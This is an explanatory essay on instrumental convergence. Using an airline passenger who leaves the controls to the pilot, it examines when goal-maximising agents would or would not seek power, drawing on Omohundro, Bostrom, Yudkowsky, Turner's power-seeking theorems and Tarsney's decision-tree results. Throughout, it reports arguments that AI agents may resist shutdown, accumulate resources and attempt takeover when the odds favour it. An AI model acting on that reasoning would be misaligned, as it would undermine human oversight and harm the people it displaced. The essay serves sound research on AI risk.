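# When outcome-maximising agents would not seek power: the scope of instrumental convergence

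## What instrumental convergence claims, and the passenger who leaves the controls alone

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict what a capable machine would do when nobody knows its goals. If the claim held without limit, an agent that cared only about results would try to gain control of almost any situation that affected those results.

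An airline passenger who cannot fly looks like a counterexample. Suppose the plane is bound for Denver and she would much rather land in Boise. Whoever holds the controls decides where the plane goes, but she leaves them to the pilot because she would probably die if she took over, not because of manners or the law. This reasoning depends little on her goals. Whether she wants to reach Boise to visit her mother or to rob a bank, she has to arrive alive, and the pilot is far more likely than she is to land the plane safely.

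Nearly any goal would give the passenger reason to leave the controls alone, though someone who wanted the plane to crash would have good reason to take them. The case also relies on the claim it seems to contradict, since staying alive is the standard example of a means that serves almost any end. It casts doubt only on whether control, like survival, is useful for almost any goal.

### Agents that rank outcomes

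The passenger reasons as an outcome-maximising agent, which ranks final outcomes and picks whatever action it expects to lead to the best ones. Some authors call such an agent a "pure consequentialist". Its final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it values only for what they lead to. The ranking need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives examples of one person who ranks a gift to charity above an expensive dinner and another who ranks his child's life above his own.

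Few actions have a certain result, so the agent also needs a way to compare risks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the word "lottery" for a probability distribution over final outcomes. Each course of action open to the passenger gives her one lottery. Staying seated puts nearly all the probability on a safe landing in Denver. Taking the controls puts a little on Boise and most of it on a crash. To rank lotteries, decision theorists give each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. They then weight each utility by the probability of the outcome and add up the results. The total is the expected utility of the act:

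EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o. P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. Predicting an agent's choices under risk therefore requires knowing how strongly it prefers each outcome to the others, as well as the order in which it ranks them. Knowing that the passenger prefers Boise to Denver is not enough to predict whether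 they will take the controls, because the answer also depends on how that gap compares with the gap between Denver and a crash.

Whether capable agents would maximise expected utility is open to dispute. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that competition and self-improvement would push them towards it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by her own standards. Rivals can exploit preferences like hers, and a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove them. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments but still assumes that agents maximise expected utility, as is standard in the AI safety literature. Outside that literature too, expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, although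 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

### From the chess robot to power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his talk on the paper, he gave the example of a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It would also gather space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these help with "almost all goals", and it would have no particular concern for anyone hurt as a result.

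The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi. If that is right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence alone. Bostrom offered convergence as another way to predict its behaviour. He wrote that certain instrumental values are convergent in that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals and situations, and concluded that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources.

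Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels whatever the circumstances. He remarked that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. A strong chess program will sacrifice a pawn at once if that gives the best chance of checkmate, even though it usually protects its pawns and an onlooker might conclude that it values them. An outcome-maximising agent would likewise take control when that leads to better results and otherwise leave it alone.

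Bostrom's list does not include power, and Tarsney notes that the concept plays little explicit part in Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. Later writers emphasised it, arguing that survival, resources, information and intelligence all add to an agent's power. Tarsney quotes one of them, Joseph Carlsmith, who holds that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Control means being the one who decides in a given matter, whether or not one decides well. The two usually go together, but a passenger who seized the yoke of an aircraft would have complete control of it and could bring about very little with it except a crash. A defender of convergence can fairly reply that a passenger who leaves the controls alone has declined control without declining any power. The reply saves the thesis but makes it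 less useful to someone who wants to know whether a machine will take over some institution or piece of infrastructure, since that is a question about control.

### Useful to have, rational to seek

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates two claims. The weaker one is that having power would be valuable to an agent. The stronger one is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue power, given the downsides of doing so, the chance of failure and the agent's other options. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his own ends, but he is not going to try to become one.

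Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction, using the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He adds a third, much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many intelligent agents would pursue instrumental values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary each month, which is a modest pursuit of power, but few people who share that hope seek dominion over everyone else. An argument that AI agents will disempower people needs the third claim, but much of what makes instrumental convergence sound obvious supports only the first, Goal Realization.

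Yudkowsky, who takes convergence much more seriously than Gallow or Thorstad do, also warns against assuming that a useful strategy is worth pursuing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. He writes on Arbital that to show a strategy is convergent, one has to show that it is better than the alternatives for most goals, not just better than doing nothing.

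The passenger's refusal is stronger than Gallow's lack of interest in becoming a billionaire. Gallow would presumably accept the money if someone gave it to him, but the passenger would turn down the pilot's seat even as a gift, because sitting in it would make her worse off. For her, control of the plane fails even the weakest of the three claims. She would still benefit from having the pilot's skill, and might even take lessons after landing. She can also seek influence over where she goes in easier ways, such as asking the airline to rebook her.

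"Most goals" also needs a definition. A common approach is to imagine a random agent, an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are drawn by chance, and ask what it would probably do. The threshold for convergence varies. Tarsney paraphrases the informal idea as the claim that a random agent is more likely than not to pursue the goal in question. Gallow counts an option as convergent if a random agent with n options has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. Yudkowsky uses an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 90% of goals. If a random agent with three options had a 40% chance of taking control, that would count as convergence on Gallow's standard, since 40% exceeds a third, but not on the other two. Some of the disagreement over how far convergence extends comes from this choice of threshold.

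### Exceptions that depend on the goal, and exceptions that do not

Every author in the debate accepts that some agents would not seek power. Gallow imagines one whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or invent technology would only delay the delivery. Exceptions like this depend on a special goal, so they do little to weaken a claim about most goals.

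The passenger is a different, goal-independent kind of exception, because agents with almost any goal would decline control in her situation. We could therefore predict this restraint without knowing an agent's goals, whereas we can predict restraint that comes from a special goal only if we know the agent has that goal. Bostrom's thesis was supposed to make agents with unknown goals predictable. It leaves room for exceptions like the passenger because he claims only that it holds across a wide range of situations, though how wide that range is remains open.

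The *Basic AI drives* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, lists both kinds under "Pathological Cases". One example is an AI with the special goal of using as few resources as possible. Another is a pair of AIs with the same goals, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take charge. This reasoning applies whether their shared goal is paperclips or human happiness. The passenger needs much less agreement with the pilot to leave the controls alone. The pilot does not care whether she gets to Boise, but it is enough that they both want to land.

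The passenger leaves the controls alone because the pilot is more competent than she is, she does not know what the instruments do, and trying to reach them would itself be dangerous. Although some of these reasons can apply without the others, all three apply on an ordinary flight, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to her restraint.

Competence is relative to the incumbent, meaning whoever holds control now and would keep it if the agent did nothing. If both pilots collapsed and nobody else on board could fly, the passenger would be no more skilled than before, but she would now have good reason to try. An agent defers when it leaves the incumbent a decision it could take itself. Bostrom allows for something similar with knowledge, since an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

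Ignorance can give an agent reason to hold back even when no expert is available to take over. Someone alone with an unlabelled switch may do best not to touch it until she finds out what it does, if waiting does little harm and a mistake would be permanent. Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The passenger who lands in Denver can still buy a ticket to Boise, which she could not do after a crash. An agent may also be unsure what its own goal requires, which could give it a reason to listen to others before acting. But keeping choices open is also one of the standard arguments for gathering power, so ignorance will not always be a reason for restraint.

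An agent may leave the controls alone because of what it would have to spend, risk or give up to take them. Imagine a passenger on a flight to Denver who is a licensed pilot, knows she flies better than the crew, and would rather go to Boise. She stays in her seat because the cockpit door is locked, a fight at altitude could kill everyone, and she would go to prison afterwards. Bostrom similarly allows that agents without cheap technology, or in competition with others of similar strength, may find that acquiring more resources is not worth the investment. Any such agent has a break-even probability, the chance of success above which trying to take control is better than leaving things as they are. The pilot would need to be almost certain of success if Denver were nearly as good as Boise, but she would try with only a small chance of success if the plane were heading for a mountain.

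## The case that almost any capable agent would seek power

The argument that capable agents will generally seek power begins with Omohundro's point, repeated in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), that more resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal could use more than modest resources. His example is an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it can use spare resources to check. Each test adds less than the one before, but an expected-utility maximiser will keep testing, and keep acquiring the means to test, as long as nothing else it could do is worth more. Similarly, a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that plan for the planet and defences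 that protect it. Bostrom expects such expansion to eventually take very few resources, because a single self-reproducing probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe.

The argument depends on gathering resources having few drawbacks. The benefit of the thousandth test is so tiny that even a small drawback or risk would stop the agent from gathering resources for it. Bostrom acknowledges this when he limits the paperclip example to cases where acquiring resources has no relevant drawback.

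Yudkowsky gives a more general condition on Arbital. An agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for each plan it might follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. He applies this to four agents that want paperclips, diamonds, a flourishing intergalactic civilisation, and a single button kept pressed for as long as possible. Even the button-presser could benefit from more resources. If its current plan keeps the button down with probability 0.999, it might raise that to 0.9999 by using up one more star.

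### A test for proposed exceptions

Yudkowsky also offers a way to judge any claim that an agent would show restraint. Suppose a superintelligence with nobody to oppose it could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. We may not be able to guess its best plan, but we should expect that plan to yield at least 10⁵⁵ paperclips, since it could always choose this one. Anyone who thinks it would show restraint therefore has to describe a restrained plan that yields more than 10⁵⁵ paperclips, not just a large number of them.

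He applies the test to the suggestion that an AI would trade with people and respect their property. Trade might well produce more paperclips than doing nothing. But if nobody can see how to make 10⁵⁵ paperclips under those rules, he would reject the claim that most agents would obey them. A critic can also use the test to refute a claim of convergence, by describing a specific alternative that does better than every known way of seeking power.

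The airline passenger passes easily because staying in her seat gives her more of almost anything she might want. The figure of 10⁵⁵ is so hard to beat because Yudkowsky assumes a superintelligence that can carry out the expansion and has no opponents. An agent with a poor chance of success would have a much lower figure to beat.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives this kind of reasoning a mathematical form. Its model divides the universe into regions, and at each step an agent chooses what to do in each region and which of its resources to use there. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region, but can act there in a way that recovers whatever resources it uses. If the resources it gains would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The same is true of a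 region the agent cares about slightly, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. The agent trades with the inhabitants only when it gains more from trade than from force. The proofs assume that extra resources are never harmful, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is "more or less omniscient", so it never misjudges whether it will gain more than it uses by trying to take something.

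### Exceptions that its defenders allow

Yudkowsky's main exception is an agent whose goal includes a penalty for its impact on the world, and whose tasks can be finished with limited effort in a limited region. Such an agent would gather only the minimum it needed. He thinks engineers would have to create it deliberately, and that if they failed, it would go back to acquiring resources. Omohundro also allows for this exception, writing that people could explicitly counteract the drives he describes. Yudkowsky accepts that in some strange situations an agent might make more paperclips by not acquiring resources. He asks anyone whose safety plan depends on such a situation to flag it as a "load-bearing assumption".

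Bostrom allows more exceptions, many of which depend on the situation. An agent might change its own final goals, for example to value keeping its promises, if others could verify the change and would then trust it in a deal. It might also decline to become more intelligent if doing so took too many resources. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

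Even a superintelligence with no rivals could have reasons to leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology, have committed itself not to build it, or doubt its own stability. Bostrom compares the last case to a world government that avoids developing weapons of mass destruction because they could cause great destruction if the government fell apart. This is fairly close to the passenger's reasoning, since the government turns down an ability because of what might happen once somebody has it.

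An agent that arrives late may find that its competitors have already secured all the resources within reach. Bostrom writes that uncertainty about whether powerful rivals exist also complicates the analysis "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". A late start or a fear of rivals can therefore create exceptions to the general case for seeking power, largely regardless of what the agent wants.

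### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a way of counting goals using Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The model has a set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with random outcomes. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns each state a number. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible on average. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the reward function.

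They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the maximum total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in s. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

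Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a state with no exit receives that state's reward forever. This reward averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. If a patient agent can choose between two such states, it takes the better one, and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4. More options therefore give an agent more power, even though it will settle on only one of them.

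These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If every agent's only goal were to be dead, death would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by permuting goals, which means keeping the same rewards but swapping which state gets which. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values the three endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit gets it in the other four. So most permutations of this goal favour staying alive, as they would with any three different numbers.

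The general proof also works by swapping. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, with different states in the same arrangement. If a goal makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a goal that makes right the better choice. Different goals always produce different goals when swapped, so at least as many permutations of a goal's rewards favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which the larger set of options at least ties.

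Such exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but the requirement is easier to meet when an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only where it ends up matters. A player who dies in Pac-Man can reach only the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other endings. Survival is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues similarly conclude that, under most reward functions, an AI that its designers could switch off would do better by avoiding shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

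These counts give every permutation of a goal the same weight. Designers do not choose rewards that way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward function. Counting possible goals is most useful for predicting a machine's behaviour when we know little about how its makers chose its goal.

### An optimal agent already knows how to fly

The agents in these theorems have different goals but are all equally skilled, so the model can't represent the passenger's inability to fly. Each agent follows an optimal policy, meaning the best of all the policies that exist, whether or not anybody could work it out. Some sequence of control movements would land the passenger's plane safely in Boise, and an agent with an optimal policy for getting there would make them. It would have good reason to want the pilot's seat, because it could reach many more destinations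 from there.

Turner and colleagues discuss this difficulty in an appendix. They point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment where the number of available actions has about ten billion digits. If the agent goes left, half of the actions then lead to one ending and half to another. If it goes right, there are three endings. One action leads to the first, another action leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. An optimal agent has more power on the right because it can reach all three endings. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only the third ending there, so it has more power on the left, where it can find both endings.

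To deal with such cases, the appendix redefines power in terms of the best policy the agent knows about, rather than the best one that exists. On this definition, the passenger would have very little power in the cockpit and would gain some by learning to fly. But the main theorems use the original definition, so they do not apply to someone in her position.

### When the more powerful route is a detour

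Even an agent that never makes a mistake will not always take the route that offers more power. Turner gives an example in a blog post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third career and still go to college afterwards. Trade school gives her more power because it leaves all three careers open.

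Suppose each career is equally likely to be the student's favourite. Two times out of three, her favourite will require college, and she will go straight there because trade school would only delay her. Otherwise she will choose trade school. Turner and colleagues calculate the power of each position in an environment with this layout as 3/4 for the equivalent of trade school and 2/3 for the equivalent of college, so two thirds of goals favour the position with less power.

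The two measures disagree because power depends on how much agents could gain, whereas convergence depends on how many of them would choose a given route. Students who want the third career lose a lot by going to college, but most students would gain nothing from trade school. The students also know which career they want before they enrol. A student who discovered her favourite career only later might do better to start at the trade school, as long as the delay did her little harm.

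Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents always seek out the future states with the most power or resources. He and his colleagues proved a narrower result. If an agent must choose between two separate sets of final states, and one set contains a copy of the other, the larger set is the better choice for most goals. They suggest that such choices may be common where actions are irreversible, but power can still be too far out of an agent's way to be worth seeking.

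### Agents that can be given new targets

Turner later criticised his own framework. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of reward functions. Rewards change a system during training, but the finished system does not necessarily set out to maximise them. He thought his later work with Tadepalli treated rewards more realistically.

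In that work, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting and produces a choice. The setting might be a utility function, the reward signal in a training run or a dial with six positions. A procedure is "retargetable" from A to B if a particular permutation turns every setting that leads to an outcome in set A into one that leads to an outcome in set B. At least as many settings then lead to B as to A. If there are n such permutations and they never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. Many procedures are retargetable, including one that picks an ending at random, but a procedure that always chooses the ghost is not.

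Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. Suppose training rewards a system for the items it holds at the end. A system that can explore only the first room will finish with a key or with nothing. One that can also explore the next three rooms could finish with a sword. This second system stays in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword, and leaves if the values are swapped. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, whatever the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, and they speculate that sufficiently advanced ones would, for most choices of reward, produce agents that seek power over people.

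Competence matters in this theorem, though it could not in the earlier ones. The passenger resembles DQN. She can't reach any destination by flying the plane, so changing her preferred destination from Boise to Reno will not send her to the cockpit. Her choice is not retargetable in the required sense, so the theorem gives no reason to expect her to take control.

It also matters whether we can retarget a decision procedure by changing the values it assigns to actions or to outcomes. Suppose a player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A procedure that only assigns values to actions will choose one of the other four under most settings of those values, and the player will die. A procedure that assigns values to outcomes will usually choose the ladder, because survival leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first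 kind of procedure as less worrying but also less useful.

### Larger and smaller sets of lotteries

The theorems so far rely on particular kinds of goal or environment, and critics, including Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, have questioned how much they matter. Tarsney sought a more general result. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy for the whole tree gives the agent one lottery over those outcomes, so each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set.

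Tarsney makes only three assumptions about the probability distribution from which a random agent's utility function is drawn. The distribution doesn't favour any outcome in advance, doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and assigns zero probability to an agent being indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares two positions, A and B, using four definitions of "larger".

| Relation | When position A gives more power than position B | What a random agent does |
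|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others as well | Chooses A more often than B |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | Every lottery in B lies strictly inside A's set, so A lets the agent adjust it slightly in any direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | After we swap some outcomes, B's lotteries are all in A's set, which also has others | May be no more likely to choose A than B |
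| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | After we swap some outcomes, B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set | Chooses A more often than B |

To prove Proposition 1, Tarsney first notes that an agent at A can do anything it could have done at B, so no agent does worse at A. Some agents do better, because for any lottery that A offers and B doesn't, some utility function ranks it above everything at B, and so do all utility functions that are similar enough. A random agent has some chance of having one of these utility functions. The rest are indifferent between A and B and choose at random, so overall a random agent is more likely to choose A than B.

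Proposition 2 shows when agents would strictly prefer A to B rather than be indifferent between them. Suppose B offers only a lottery with three equally likely outcomes, while A offers the same lottery and also lets the agent move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another can do better at A by moving those five points from its least favourite outcome to its favourite. Such an agent would even accept a small risk of something bad to reach A.

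Tarsney argues that these two results cover several familiar instrumental goals. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get that lottery by doing nothing, so staying alive gives an agent at least as large a set of lotteries. Free information never makes the set smaller, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. If money, energy and computing power help with every goal, they come close to satisfying the second relation.

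But few real choices have this form, because taking one option usually means giving up something that another would have allowed. Permutation allows for this by counting how much an agent can control, regardless of which outcomes it controls, but the result is weaker. In Tarsney's example for Proposition 3, an agent can go up and accept a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Or it can go down and choose between two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other gives outcome 2 a probability of 2/3 and outcomes 1 and 3 a probability of 1/6 each. Going down offers more power, but the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up and the others will go down, so the split is even.

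Under Proposition 4, the more powerful position has extra room in every direction. This is enough to make agents prefer it when they would otherwise have slightly preferred the less powerful position. Some agents still prefer the less powerful position because they care a great deal about an outcome that only that position makes likely.

Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, are certain that their goals will not change, and care only about final outcomes. If an agent might instead dislike seeking power for its own sake, no goal would be certain to attract every agent. Tarsney suspects that power would still be the more likely choice, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. His trees can represent incompetence by giving a branch a high chance of crashing. Neither of the passenger's two options includes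 all the lotteries that the other offers. Many pairs of positions are like this, and Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking by power could predict what a random agent would choose.

### Absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser would be content with absolute power, since an agent that has it can choose its favourite outcome and could not do better. Absolute power is probably impossible, but the value of a position changes smoothly as its set of lotteries changes, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as well off.

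How much an agent would risk for such power depends on what it already has. Suppose that its favourite outcome is worth 1, its least favourite is worth 0, and a failed attempt would lead to the least favourite. The agent would then try for absolute power if its chance of success were higher than the value it places on leaving things as they are. An agent that values its present prospects at 0.2 would need more than a 20% chance, while one that values them at 0.95 would need more than a 95% chance. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a great deal by trying.

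It is uncertain whether future AI agents will have such an opportunity. If they live in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and seeking more is dangerous, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of fairly little use in predicting their behaviour. An agent can also sometimes have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's gain in power will at least partly be another's loss.

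Tarsney thinks the exact odds matter little to the case for concern, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He is more interested in how likely such an agent is to try when it has only a limited chance of success and much to lose if it fails. To calculate that, we would need well-founded assumptions about how the agent acquired its goals and what it would give up by trying.

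## Leaving control with someone more competent

Suppose, for illustration, that the passenger values landing in Boise at 1, landing in Denver at 0.6 and a crash at 0. The pilot is certain to land in Denver. If the passenger takes the controls, she will land in Boise with probability p and crash otherwise. Staying in her seat is worth 0.6 and taking over has an expected value of p, so she should take over only if her chance of landing safely is above 60%. If that chance is 5%, taking over is worth a twelfth as much as staying seated.

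The threshold is 60% only because Denver is worth 0.6 to her. If the police were waiting for her there and it were worth only 0.03, a 5% chance would be enough. The pilot's skill matters too. If the pilot lands safely with probability q and Denver is worth d, she should take over only if

p > q × d

Greater competence can therefore make up for less shared interest, and vice versa. A pilot who is certain to land somewhere worth 0.3 to her is as good for her as one with a 50% chance of landing somewhere worth 0.6. But if the pilot's destination is as bad for her as a crash, no amount of skill gives her a reason to leave the controls alone.

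### How many goals favour staying seated

It seems nearly any goal would keep the passenger in her seat. We can test this by drawing her goals at random. Tarsney suggests, as a project for future research, giving each outcome a utility that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With only three outcomes, we can do the calculation by hand. It is an illustration, not one of Tarsney's results.

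Assume that a passenger at the controls could also crash the plane on purpose. Half of all random agents prefer a crash to Denver, because neither outcome has an advantage in the draw. All of them take the controls, since they can at least make sure of a crash. The other half prefer Denver to a crash, and they take over only if they like Boise even more and their chance of landing there is above the break-even probability:

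(Denver − crash) / (Boise − crash)

There are six equally likely ways to rank the three outcomes, so one agent in six puts Boise first, Denver second and a crash last. For these agents, Denver's utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two. The break-even probability is therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the chance that it is below p is simply p. Adding the two groups gives

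P(takes over) = 1/2 + p/6

With p = 0.05, a random agent that can barely fly has about a 51% chance of taking the controls.

Tarsney's relations of power help explain this odd result. The inclusion relation does not rank the passenger's two options, because each offers a lottery that the other lacks. She can be certain of landing in Denver only if she stays in her seat, since any landing she attempts has a 95% chance of ending in a crash, and she can get a 5% chance of landing in Boise only in the cockpit. But Tarsney's third relation allows us to swap outcomes before comparing the options. If we swap Denver with the crash, the certainty of Denver becomes the certainty of a crash, which she can easily bring about in the cockpit. The cockpit therefore gives her more power on this definition, and Tarsney's theorem implies that a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as to stay seated.

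In the calculation, a crash is as likely to be an agent's favourite outcome as its least favourite. Among agents that rank the crash last, half prefer Denver to Boise and never take over. The other half take over with probability p, so the takeover probability for the whole group is p/2, or 2.5% when p = 0.05. Nearly all of these agents stay seated, whichever city they prefer and however strongly.

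We therefore need a reason to think that most agents would want to avoid a crash. One reason, as in the Pac-Man example, is that survival leaves more outcomes open. Suppose that from either city the passenger could bring about any one of n further outcomes without losing any utility, and that we draw a utility at random for each of these outcomes and for the crash. Then taking the controls helps only an agent that prefers the crash to all n outcomes. The chance of that is 1/(n + 1), which is 50% when n is 1 and 1% when n is 99.

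Travelling from Denver to Boise takes time and money, so a passenger who had to be in Boise within the hour might still gamble. But for most goals, a delay is far less damaging than death. Her restraint is therefore nearly independent of her goal, but only because survival, itself a convergent aim, is useful for so many goals.

### Experts who want something slightly different

Economists have studied a similar choice in organisations. A principal, the person with the right to decide, can hand a decision to an expert who knows more but has somewhat different aims. Unlike the passenger, the principal starts out with control, but she also has to weigh the expert's better information against the harm those different aims could cause.

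An airline might have to decide how much spare fuel to load on a flight, from 0 to 1 tonne. The best amount for the airline, s, depends on the weather. The captain knows the weather, but as far as the airline knows, s is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The captain is more cautious than the airline and would always load s + b. The airline's loss is the square of the difference between the amount loaded and s.

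If the airline lets the captain decide, it always gets b tonnes too much and loses b². If it decides without any information, its best choice is half a tonne, and its average loss is

∫₀¹ (1/2 − s)² ds = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Delegating is better when b² is less than 1/12, or when b is below about 0.289. The airline should accept a captain who always loads a quarter of a tonne too much, because its own guess would be wrong by more than that on many flights. The less an agent knows compared with the expert, the more disagreement it should accept. If the airline already knew s to within a range of a tenth of a tonne, for example, it should tolerate a bias of only about 0.029.

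The airline could instead ask the captain about the weather and make the decision itself. But if it believed the captain's answer, the captain would overstate the headwinds to get more fuel. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when both sides understand this. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy, the expert divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the true state is in.

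With b = 0.1, the captain can credibly report only that the flight needs a low or a high amount of fuel. Let c be the dividing point. The airline responds to each report by loading the midpoint of that interval, which is c/2 for low and (1 + c)/2 for high. A captain who sees that s is exactly c must be indifferent between the two reports, so the amount he wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between the airline's two responses:

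c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 1/2 − 2b = 0.3

The airline therefore loads 0.15 tonnes after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. Its average loss is about 0.031, which is much better than guessing but about three times the loss of 0.01 from letting the captain decide.

A smaller bias allows more intervals. With N intervals, the airline's average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the airline would lose if the intervals were all the same size, and the second is the extra loss because their sizes differ. Advice carries information only if there are at least two intervals, and then the second term alone is at least b². So in this example, delegating is better than asking for advice whenever the advice would be of any use.

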